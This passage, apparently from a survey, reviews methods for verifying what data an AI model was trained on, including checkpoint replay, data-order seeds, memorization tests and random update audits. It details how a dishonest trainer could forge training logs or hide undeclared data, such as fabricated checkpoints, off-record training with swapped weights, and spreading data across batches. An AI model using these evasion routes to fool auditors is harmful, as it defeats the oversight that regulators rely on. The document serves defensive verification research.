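The true example now moves the weight to 0.8 and the false one moves it to 1.1. A replacement that works at one point in training can therefore fail at another, and a trainer who goes through the same data many times has to find a new replacement for each pass.

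Swapping in a false example is harder with larger models. If the prediction is wx + b, the false example must also match the gradient for b, which is the prediction error. At w = 0 and b = 0, that error is −1 for the true example and −2 for the false one, so the swap no longer works. When the error is not zero, dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b gives x, and the error then determines y, so no other example can produce the same two gradients. Suliman and colleagues prove a similar result for fully connected classifiers, the plainest type of neural network. They show that two different examples cannot have the same gradient when each batch holds one example.

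Batches of several examples restore some of the freedom, since only the averages have to match. In the model with w and b both at zero, the batch (2, 1), (1, 2) has the same average gradient as the batch (4, 1), (0, 2). Suliman and colleagues prove that a fully connected network has infinitely many such alternatives if

db > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of inputs per example, b here is the number of examples in the batch, and d₁ is the width of the network's first hidden layer. The left side counts the numbers that the forger can change, and the right side counts the conditions they have to satisfy. For 32 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, and a first layer eight units wide, the forger has 25,088 numbers and 6,528 conditions.

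Most false batches with matching gradients could not be real data, because an image file stores each pixel as one of 256 values and a label names exactly one class. Suliman and colleagues constructed false batches whose gradients matched to within about 10⁻⁷, but their method does not guarantee pixel values that an image could contain. A verifier would immediately reject a batch with impossible values.

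### How large is the forger's error?

Practical attacks therefore produce only an approximate match. According to Suliman and colleagues, Thudi and colleagues introduced the approach and proved that a forger can get within any tolerance above zero, provided the forger can draw unlimited data from the right distribution and use batches of any size. Their actual attack simply draws many random batches from the permitted data and keeps the one whose update lands closest to the next checkpoint. Kong and colleagues made the search faster. A later version replaces each unwanted example with the most similar permitted one from the same class.

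Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier should accept no error, because a computer given the same random seed, software and hardware should reproduce each step exactly. Any difference is therefore evidence of forgery. They proved that the existing attacks could not achieve zero error on the models they studied. Suliman and colleagues agree that this standard can be met on the original hardware, but consider it unrealistic when the verifier has to use different hardware. They think the verifier should instead ask whether forging errors are small enough to pass for rounding errors.

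They measured reproduction error on four small networks, including a text classifier with the transformer design that language models use, and repeated each replay ten times. With 32-bit numbers, the largest error after one step was no more than about 10⁻⁶ for any of the networks, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights. Batch size and model size made little difference. The number format and the hardware mattered more, as the results for LeNet, a digit classifier with 61,706 weights, show:

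| Setting | Largest reproduction error in one step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, same type of GPU | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit, different type of GPU | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit, deterministic settings, same type of GPU | 0 |
| 32-bit, deterministic settings, different type of GPU | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (float16) | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Deterministic settings removed the error on matching hardware, but made it ten times larger between two Nvidia chips, the RTX 4090 and the Tesla V100. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing on its own RTX 4090 could therefore reject an honest trainer who had used a V100. Raising the tolerance would reduce that risk, but would also make it easier for a forged log to pass.

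Forging errors were usually far larger than reproduction errors. When the attack had to replace every example in a batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error with 32-bit or float16 numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16. A verifier who had measured their own reproduction error would easily detect the forgery.

Replacing a single example was much harder to notice, because the others in the batch stayed the same. With 32-bit and float16 numbers, the forging error was between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error. With bfloat16 and one replacement in a batch of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the reproduction error and otherwise about ten times as large. Examples that the model already predicted well were the easiest to hide, because their small gradients contributed little to the update. The attack did worse early in training, when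 most examples have large gradients.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that the existing attacks would not fool a well-informed verifier. Their results support this, but the case in which the gap nearly closed is also the one most like language-model training, where bfloat16 is common and batches are very large. If the company shuffled ten million tokens of forum text evenly through the 18,000 batches of the GPT-2 run, the forum would supply only about 0.1% of each batch, which would make its posts easier to replace. But the model would be seeing each post for the first time, when its loss is high and the post is harder to replace. The company would also need a convincing replacement in nearly every batch, because it could not know which ones the verifier would replay. The largest network in the study had 5.7 million weights, so the results do not show which effect would matter more in a large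 language model.

The tests also assumed a checkpoint after every step. Jia and colleagues found that when checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart, rounding errors build up even in honest training, so the verifier has to accept a larger difference at the end. A forger could then choose its replacements for the whole stretch together instead of matching each step.

No one has proved that a forger cannot find valid data with exactly the right gradient. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search is computationally infeasible even for simple linear models, but their proofs cover only fully connected networks and do not rule out a better search method. Any forger, though, must know the weights at the step they want to falsify, as the example with w = 0 and w = 1 shows. A trainer who had to commit to the data and their order before training could therefore not choose replacements to fit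 the weights.

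## Fixing the data order in advance and checking for memorization

In 2023, Shavit proposed this kind of commitment as one approach to the Proof-of-Training-Transcript problem. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript, and the verifier must establish that it is the original record of the run that produced the weights, or something very close to it.

This is harder than settling an ownership dispute, because the trainer already has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than a thief would. Shavit leaves the problem open but suggests several ways to make forgery harder:

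- **Restrict the starting weights.** Every run must start from weights that a public random-number program generates from a short seed. Otherwise a trainer could report one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one stopped.
- **Commit before training.** The trainer fixes the data and settings at the start, through the hash that the chips log in Shavit's design.
- **Keep some tests secret.** The trainer has to submit its transcript without knowing how the verifier will check it. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

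Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, built a protocol around the first two ideas. It doesn't need a hash logged at the start of the run, because the seed comes from the data.

### A seed made from the data

The trainer puts the dataset in some initial order, hashes every item, joins the hashes end to end, adds a number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

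Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, and ∘ joins two strings. The trainer's number, s_rand, has only 32 bits and lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Two public programs then expand the seed s into long sequences that look random but are always the same for the same seed. One sequence supplies the starting weights and the other the order of the data. The trainer leaves the last items in that order out of training and uses them as the validation set, a sample of similar text. A verifier who has the data, or only the hashes of its items, can recompute all of this.

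Changing one bit of one item changes that item's hash, and therefore the seed, the starting weights and the whole data order. Suppose the company in the running example trained on a dataset that included the exploit forums, and afterwards wants to declare the same dataset with the forum posts swapped for recipes. The new seed would not give the real starting weights, and it would also change where the other pages fall in the data order. In the GPT-2 run, with its 18 stretches between checkpoints, each page would have only about a one in 18 chance of staying in the stretch where the model was trained on it. The company could try other recipes or other values of s_rand, but it could only guess, and getting 20 particular pages back into their original stretches would take about 10²⁵ attempts.

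The seed prevents several of the forgeries that work against simple replay. A forger can no longer pick starting weights close to the target, or present the result of an undisclosed earlier run as a random start. It also can't design a batch to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix all the data before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches that batch. Choi and colleagues note that a forger could theoretically get around this with data that has the desired effect on almost any weights, but they know of no way to make such data. A dataset-derived order would also stop a developer from cheating the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues by making up the training order afterwards.

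A forger might instead try many seeds, hoping that honest training on false data would happen to end near the released weights. This would be easy with a linear model, since training leads to roughly the same weights from any start. For deep networks, Choi and colleagues argue informally that it is infeasible. The units in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. Random initialization and ordinary training are equally likely to produce any of the resulting copies of the released weights. If the copies are far apart, the chance of landing near one particular copy is negligible. Choi and colleagues assume that the copies are far apart, show that this assumption can fail in special cases, and leave it for others to analyse.

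A more serious limitation is that the seed constrains only the data the trainer declares. The company could compute the seed from its permitted pages, train on them in the required order, and insert batches of forum posts in between. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their other tests to detect the added data.

### Measuring what the model has just learned

The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints came from training on the declared data in the required order. Replaying every stretch would settle this but cost as much as training. Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper sign: language models briefly overfit to the text they have just seen. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorized an item d by comparing its loss on d with its average loss on the validation set D_v:

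M(d, W) = (average loss of W on D_v) − (loss of W on d)

A positive value means that the model predicts the item better than comparable text it never saw. Some pages are simply easier than others, so the more useful quantity is the change from one checkpoint to the next:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loss on a page falls from 3.42 to 3.33 between two checkpoints, while the average validation loss falls from 3.40 to 3.38. M rises from −0.02 to 0.05, so ΔM is 0.07. The page's loss falls by 0.09, but 0.02 of that is general improvement that the validation pages share.

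The main experiment used the GPT-2 run described earlier, which trained on web text. For each stretch of data, average memorization peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, then gradually declined. This pattern disappeared when the researchers grouped the pages in a random order instead of the true order. The pattern also appeared in a run that went through the data twice.

The researchers also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models, where it was often detectable in a sample of only 0.1% of the data. It weakened towards the end of training, as the learning rate shrank. It was hard to detect in the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest model, but was still clear in those of the largest.

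Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured nearly the same thing using difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Applied to neighbouring checkpoints, this amounts to averaging ΔM over a stretch of data. They used about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, and covered Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They too found that the immediate effect followed the learning rate.

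The memorization effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70-million-weight model retained nothing measurable. Even in the larger models, many stretches of data had left no statistically significant trace by the end of the first pass through the training set. A verifier therefore needs the intermediate checkpoints, and these tests may be unreliable on very small models.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity holds a different trace of training order. After a model was fine-tuned on six datasets in turn, its average activity on each dataset lined up in the order of training. Training again on one dataset moved that dataset to the "most recent" end, and the signal remained after 30 passes over all six mixed together. Six separate fine-tuning stages are much easier to tell apart than neighbouring stretches of shuffled web text, so it's unclear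 whether a verifier could use this on a pre-training run.

### Testing the order and bounding what was skipped

To test the order, the verifier first estimates the median ΔM at a checkpoint for the training data as a whole. It then samples items that the trainer says came just before that checkpoint and counts how many are above the median. If the declared order is false, each item has a 50% chance of being above the median, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The verifier can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs few items from each. It can use this test to identify which stretch between checkpoints an item belongs to, but not the item's exact position, so the trainer must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

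A trainer might also skip some of the declared data. Skipped items should look like validation items, because the model saw neither. The verifier picks a low cut-off, such as the value of ΔM that only 10% of validation items fall below, and measures what share of the declared items fall below it. Let κ be the share of the stretch that the trainer skipped, and F the share of a group that is below the cut-off. Then

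F(declared) = κ · F(validation) + (1 − κ) · F(trained)

The last term can't be negative. Dropping it and dividing by F(validation) gives an upper bound on the skipped share:

λ = F(declared) / F(validation) ≥ κ

Suppose the trainer skipped 40% of a stretch, and 10% of the skipped items but only 1% of the trained items fall below the cut-off. Then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6% of the declared items fall below it, so λ is 4.6% / 10% = 0.46. The verifier could conclude that the trainer skipped at most 46% of the stretch. If the trainer had skipped nothing, λ would be 0.1.

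The derivation assumes that the trainer skipped items at random. A trainer who deliberately left out pages that had near-copies elsewhere in the stretch could make λ too low, because learning from the copies would also lower the loss on the skipped pages. In the conference version of the paper, Choi and colleagues add that λ can fall slightly below the true share when almost no trained items are below the cut-off, as happened in their GPT-2 experiment. A high λ doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which stretches to replay.

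### The whole protocol and its cost

The verifier combines these tests with some older ones:

1. Check that the last checkpoint matches the released weights.
2. Hash the dataset, compute the seed, and derive the data order and validation set.
3. Check that the starting weights match the seed, and reject the transcript if they don't.
4. For every stretch, run the order test and calculate λ. Check also that the validation loss changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring stretches. Put any stretch that fails on a list for replay.
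5. Add some randomly chosen stretches to the list.
6. Replay everything on the list and compare the results with the logged checkpoints.

If the verifier samples 1% of the items, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier measures the loss on each sampled item at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation data and of the training data as a whole. That makes four measurements per sampled item, each taking about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓.

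This figure doesn't include replay, which could take much more compute. Replaying two of the 18 stretches in the GPT-2 run would add 11% to the compute used for training. But the tests that need little compute cover every stretch, which removes the main advantage forgers had over a verifier with only enough compute to replay a few.

### Four simulated attacks

Choi and colleagues tried four frauds on their GPT-2 model.

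**Joining two runs.** The trainer reports the early checkpoints of a harmless run, followed by the later checkpoints of the run that produced the model. The company could use this to hide forum data from early in the real run. In the simulation, the switch came after the ninth checkpoint, and the weights jumped much further there than in any honestly reported stretch, as in earlier work on replay. The memorization test revealed the join without any replay, because the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of the data declared before the join.

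**Inventing checkpoints in between.** To avoid a visible jump, the trainer can fill the gap with weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side. Evenly spaced false checkpoints of this kind had previously fooled verifiers who replayed training with a loose tolerance. The researchers trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and invented the rest of the path to the final weights. They could space the invented checkpoints so that the validation loss exactly matched the curve of an honest run. But these checkpoints had not memorized the data supposedly used just before them, and a 1% sample was enough to show it. The result was the same when they invented the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th in a one-billion-weight Pythia run.

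A forger could briefly train each fake checkpoint on the declared data so that it shows the expected memorization. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues suggest that the extra change in the weights might reveal this, but they don't report an experiment that tests this.

To test whether skipped data could be detected, the researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch of training data and calculated λ from a 1% sample, repeating this with 20 random seeds. Even the 5% cut was consistently distinguishable from honest training. The bound was tight for the Pythia models with 410 million and one billion weights, but too loose to be useful for the one with 70 million. For the one-billion-weight model, λ on honest data was still only about 0.05 when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so trainers may be able to save them less often.

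The memorization test failed to detect secretly added data, the type of fraud that matters most for an exclusion claim. The researchers chose one stretch of training and added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code. In both cases, the memorization scores for the declared data looked normal. A verifier can't measure how well a model has memorized data that the verifier doesn't know about.

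The added data did leave other signs. The weights moved unusually far during the altered stretch, and replaying that stretch produced a noticeably different checkpoint. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, replay also exposed an addition of 1/32 (about 3%). If the trainer deletes an equal amount of declared data to keep the weights from moving too far, the test for skipped data might catch the deletion. If the trainer spreads the additions across the whole run, no single stretch stands out, but any stretch the verifier picks at random to replay will contain some of the added data.

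### How much undeclared data could slip through

How well these defences work depends on how much data the trainer adds. Each GPT-2 stretch covers about 490 million tokens, so the smallest addition tested was roughly 25 million tokens of code. The ten million tokens of forum posts in the running example would add 2% to one stretch, or about 0.1% to each if the company spread them over all 18. Random replay would then always cover some of the forum data, but the experiments don't show whether such a small addition would stand out from reproduction error. Replacing declared pages with the posts in a single stretch would skip 2% of it, less than half the smallest cut in the experiments.

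In their preprint, Choi and colleagues wrote that replay could detect even small additions to the training data. In the conference version, they claimed only that it could detect a significant amount of added data, or data from a different distribution, and said that a modest amount in a few stretches could escape detection. Liu and Sharma later found in their own comparison that the memorization approach could not reliably detect added data.

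A verifier with a list of flagged sources may have copies of the forum posts, an advantage that these experiments didn't use. It could then calculate ΔM for the posts at every checkpoint. A sudden rise at one checkpoint, with no similar rise for comparable posts that were never online, would suggest that the model had just trained on the forums. This should be more sensitive than testing the finished model, since the model would have seen the posts more recently. The company could weaken the signal by placing the posts just after a checkpoint, hundreds of steps before the next one, or remove most of it by training on paraphrases.

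### What else the protocol misses

Choi and colleagues say their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, because both can involve very small amounts of data. A trainer could also install a backdoor by changing the weights slightly by hand, or train on undeclared data at a lower learning rate than the one reported, so that the weights don't move suspiciously far. Replaying that stretch of training should expose the mismatch, but the check on weight movement wouldn't flag it for replay.

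They did not test combinations of attacks either, a weakness that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out. An obvious combination to try would be adding forum data, deleting the same amount of declared data, and lowering the learning rate during the same stretch of training.

The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The trainer needs all the data to compute the seed before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the data during training. If the data instead arrives in batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each one, but this works only if every batch is big enough that the trainer can't find a convenient order by trying seeds. Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn most language models into assistants, so the protocol could at best verify the earlier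 stages of their training.

All the experiments used language models trained for one or two passes over their data. Image models are often trained for many passes, and Choi and colleagues expect that the memorization tests would need adjusting for them. Such tests may still work after many passes. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small language models for up to ten passes, reshuffling the data each time, and could still detect the order of many of the earlier passes in the finished models.

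Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than these technical gaps. The verifier needs the training data, the weights and the code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could hand over only hashes and load the real files onto a secure cluster, as Shavit had proposed. If the trainer used a Merkle tree instead of the long string of hashes, it could reveal only the items that the verifier samples. The rest of the data would stay private, but the verifier would need another way to search it for flagged pages.

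The verifier also needs hardware that can replay part of a very large run, which few organisations outside the leading companies have. The preprint sketches a way around this. The verifier picks a suspicious stretch of training and asks the trainer to rerun it, saving checkpoints much closer together. The verifier then applies the same tests to the new checkpoints, picks a shorter stretch, and repeats the process until the stretch is short enough to replay on its own hardware. Choi and colleagues leave the design of such a protocol to future work.

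## Recording every update and replaying a random sample

The memorization tests by Choi and colleagues miss undeclared data, and a forger who knows that the verifier will replay the largest updates can cheat in the smaller ones. Replaying randomly chosen steps avoids both problems, and the verifier can calculate in advance how many replays it needs. The method requires a record of the whole run that the trainer can't change afterwards, and a way to tell a false step from a genuine one with rounding noise.

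### How many replays are enough

Suppose a log consists of equal segments and a fraction s of them is false, meaning that honest training on the declared data would not lead to the recorded result. A segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − s. If the verifier picks k segments independently, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one false segment is therefore

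1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) consider a log in which 10% of the segments are false. If the verifier replays k segments chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9ᵏ. Reducing that chance to 5% or less takes 29 replays, whether the log has 1,000 segments or a million.

A verifier who never picks the same segment twice is slightly more likely to catch a false step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that ten such draws from a 200-step run have a 40.9% chance of hitting at least one of ten false steps, while the formula, which allows repeats, gives 40.1%.

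The number of false steps depends on how the company hides the data. In the 18,000-step GPT-2 run, it could put its ten million tokens of forum text into a few batches or spread them over many. It could also train on them without logging the updates, then insert the resulting weights into the log at a single step. The table assumes that a replay always exposes a false step.

| How the company uses the forum text | False steps | Chance that 180 replays (1%) hit one | Replays for a 95% chance |
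|---|---|---|---|
| Trains off the record and swaps in the weights | 1 | 1% | 17,100 |
| Fills whole batches with it | 21 | 19% | about 2,400 |
| Makes it a tenth of each affected batch | 204 | 87% | about 260 |
| Spreads it evenly over the run | 18,000 | 100% | 1 |

The company can make the false steps hard to find by concentrating the forum posts in a few steps, or hard to recognise by spreading the posts so that they make up only about 0.1% of each batch. Random replay can therefore counter both strategies only if the comparison is exact or nearly so.

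The swapped weights would probably cause an unusually large jump, so a verifier could check suspicious-looking steps as well as random ones. Xia and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning outsourced by a client. They ranked the steps by the reported change in loss and the reported update size, used most of their checks on the top 15%, and drew the rest from the whole run. In one 100-step run, they simulated cheating by quadrupling the learning rate at five steps. The mixed method needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of picking at least one of those steps, compared with 37 for purely random draws, and the audit took 49% less time.

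When the cheating trainer skipped five updates instead, none of them ranked in the top 15%. The mixed method then needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than random sampling. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real verifier would not have. The random draws remain necessary because the trainer reports the figures used for the ranking and could smooth them.

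### Why the draw has to come last

The trainer has to commit to the log before anyone draws the sample, or it could compute the chosen segments honestly and falsify the rest. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the trainer hashes a record of every step into a chain and a Merkle tree, and the verifier acknowledges the result. They then take the next number from a public random beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals, and combine it with the hash of the log to choose the steps. Neither side can predict or steer the choice. (The prototype used random numbers generated on the spot instead of a beacon.)

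If the verifier waits until the end of the run to draw segments, the trainer has to store every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues instead have the trainer commit after each pass over the data. The verifier then draws some segments from that pass, and the trainer deletes the others, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier plans ten draws and has made all ten by the middle of the run, the trainer knows that it can fabricate the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer can't use past draws to predict future ones.

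The log also has to describe one continuous run that ends in the released model. Otherwise a trainer could commit to an honest run and release a different model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the released weights. The verifier needs only the hashes for this check.

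### Statistics that look honest

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a verifier could rely on statistics that the trainer reports for every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. They trained small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, on physics data, photographs of cats and dogs, and handwritten digits. To fabricate a run, the simulated trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the log with statistics from its last real pass over the data, plus a little noise.

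None of the three statistical detectors tested could recognise the fabricated runs. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, a detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. But on two of the three kinds of network, one of the same detectors picked out runs with corrupted training data 98% to 100% of the time.

Replaying ten segments of 50 steps worked much better. When the trainer had skipped 10% of the run, between 31% and 49% of the fabrications went undetected, compared with the 35% predicted by the formula. When it had skipped 30%, 2% to 4% went undetected, and when it had skipped half, none did.

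In the worst group, 22 of 45 fabrications went undetected, 21 of them because the verifier never sampled a skipped segment. The remaining case is more worrying because the verifier did sample a segment that the trainer had abandoned after 35 of its 50 steps, but the mismatch was within the tolerance. Training on photographs did not repeat exactly on the GPU, so Nguyen and colleagues had to set a loose tolerance for it. Depending on the run, the verifier accepted an error of between 5% and 84% of the distance that the weights had moved during the segment, so it would not detect a few undeclared pages.

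### Making replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues remove the rounding differences between types of GPU by having the trainer record how it rounded. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding normally erases the difference. Rounding can fail to do so when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

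The same thing happens when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU might calculate 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "down" and the auditor rounds down too. The trainer logs a direction only when the result is close to a halfway point, because copying the direction in other cases can cause errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who rounded down like the trainer would get 1.

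Srivastava and colleagues used this method to produce identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights that they trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the bigger problem. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, with only 512 tokens in each batch. At the same rate per token, the log for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take roughly 300 terabytes. The auditor needs only 20 to 25 of the logged directions in each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

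A dishonest trainer could choose the logged directions to influence the result. With n close calls, it could pick from 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of them would still come from training on the declared data, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not insert a backdoor of its choice this way.

Another approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that does this but makes training about 60% slower for a Llama model with one billion weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and they published its data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step of its training, bit for bit, on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. The order of the data depends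 only on a seed and the list of files, so one computer can rebuild the batches that a cluster used.

Both methods require the trainer to change how it trains. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) shift the work to the verifier. They tested the matrix units in three generations of Nvidia chips to learn how the units round and in what order they add, then reproduced the multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A verifier would still have to reproduce the other operations in a training step.

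If the verifier can get the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer, deterministic settings may be enough for an exact replay. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. The settings and record-keeping made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, and the slowdown was greater for longer texts.

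### Finding the first disputed step

Exact replay also makes it possible to settle an argument between a trainer and an auditor without repeating the whole run a third time. Under the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor retrains the model, and both sides build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints. They then search for the place where they first disagree:

1. They compare the roots of the two trees. If the roots match, the trainer passes.
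2. If not, they compare the hashes for the two halves of the run and move to the earlier half that differs.
3. They keep halving until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, where the first matches and the second does not.
4. A judge repeats the training between these two checkpoints and sees whose result is correct.

With 18,000 checkpoints, the search takes about 15 rounds. The auditor cannot win with a false accusation, because the judge would find the trainer's result correct. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

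This method would catch a single false step anywhere in the run, including one where the company swapped in other weights, because the auditor repeats every step. But it takes at least as much computation as the training did. Srivastava and colleagues assume that at least one auditor is honest, and the auditor has to see the data.

Arun and colleagues reduce the judge's work. Once the two sides have found the first disputed step, they compare hashes for each operation inside it, and the judge recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The two sides also store fewer checkpoints. Each keeps 20 at first, then retrains the disputed stretch to produce 20 more within it, and repeats this until the dispute narrows to a single step. The extra training is less than 6% of the original run.

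Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the audit among many people, each replaying individual steps of the published run. Confirming every step from the random starting weights onwards would establish completeness. But the auditors would have to coordinate, because if each picked steps at random, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked after as many replays as the run has steps.

### Setting a tolerance on gradients

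*OVIG* lets the trainer and verifier use different hardware and ordinary software, and accepts small differences between their results. Unlike earlier replay schemes, it compares gradients. After replaying a randomly chosen interval, the verifier calculates the gradient twice on the same batch, once at its own final weights and once at the weights the trainer recorded. If the trainer was honest, the two gradients should be almost the same.

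To decide what counts as almost the same, someone first replays a few intervals of honest training on a range of GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. The limits are three times the largest differences recorded. They apply across the whole distribution, from the weights whose gradients differ least to those whose gradients differ most, so a forger can't hide a large change to a few weights by keeping the average difference normal.

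In tests on ten types of GPU with language, image-recognition and image-generation models, honest steps exceeded the limits at most 0.433% of the time, even without the factor of three. The check caught every tampered interval that the verifier replayed, including those where the trainer had dropped a tenth of a batch or changed one token of the input. This is encouraging for data verification, although one token would be a much smaller share of a pre-training batch with half a million tokens.

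The *OVIG* experiments also included an attacker who knew the rule and pushed each update towards a chosen wrong answer as hard as the check allowed. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions both with no check and under a version of the memorization test by Choi and colleagues, but none under *OVIG*. Comparing weights, as Jia and colleagues had done, also stopped the attack when checkpoints were one step apart. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, every attempt got past that comparison, but none got past the comparison of gradients.

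Total computation rises modestly, by 14.3%, when a committee of five replays 5% of the intervals, each 2,000 steps long. That estimate is for fine-tuning a single layer with about 25 million weights, a much smaller task than pre-training a large model.

A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including a particular false interval, so *OVIG* also requires the trainer to pay a deposit, which is lost after a failed check. In the paper's example, a deposit of $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when the committee replays 5% of the intervals, and $2,436 is enough when it replays 1%. Such sums might deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but a company hiding a source from a regulator could have far more to gain. The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that nobody has inflated the limits.

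### Checking each update during training

Liu and Sharma do away with the stored checkpoints by checking updates while training is still going on. A recording program runs on the trainer's own machine and handles each update in the same way:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. Afterwards, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
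3. It hashes these fingerprints together with the record so far and a secret, which produces a random number.
4. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of the range, the program repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key, so that nobody can rewrite the entry later.

The draw still comes after the commitment, but the trainer has to keep the old state for only one update. The draws are independent, which avoids the problem Nguyen and colleagues found with a fixed number of draws. Later, the verifier checks the chain of entries and confirms that the released model matches it.

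Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program first condenses the weights with a projection. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5, and the program keeps only the sum 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. A forger could keep the sum at 5.8 only by changing both weights, for instance to 3.8 and 4.4. The real system calculates many such sums for every row of weights and hashes the results. If it calculates l sums for a row, a change that leaves all of them the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. During a replay, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to expose a forger who has changed many weights than one who has changed few.

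For the data, the program records a secure hash of each batch and a simpler hash of every short run of tokens in it. An outsider with a copy of a forum post can hash it in the same way and look for matches, without seeing the rest of the training data. In most other replay schemes, the verifier has to obtain the declared data before searching it for flagged sources. But the search finds only exact wording, so a trainer who paraphrased the posts, or changed a word in every short run, would leave no match.

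Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest one on two GPUs took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. The overhead is lowest when a model is split across several GPUs, because the program can copy data while the GPUs exchange results.

They then substituted, added and removed training data. The system checked 1% of updates and almost always caught all three kinds of tampering once the amount of tampering reached the level that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The measured detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system outperformed the memorization test, particularly at detecting added data.

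In another test, they took an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts without changing the projection. The projection revealed every altered model they report, even when they restricted the changes to directions that should not have affected it.

### What the recording program leaves open

The tests of data tampering spread the false updates evenly over the run. If 1% of updates are checked, a trainer who falsifies n of them has at least a 0.99ⁿ chance of escaping detection. That minimum is under 1% for 500 false updates, but 81% for 21 and 99% for one. The company could train on the forums off the record, swap the result into the recorded run at a single update, and almost always go undetected. An outsider could not see the jump, because the record contains only hashes of the projections. An obvious fix would be for the program to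 also replay every unusually large update.

The same arithmetic applies to a trainer who abandons a run whenever the program catches a false update, then starts again. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register every attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They add that a dishonest trainer would in practice need about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks. That is true for a trainer who falsifies about 460 updates, but one who falsifies 21 would usually succeed on the first attempt, so the register of attempts is essential.

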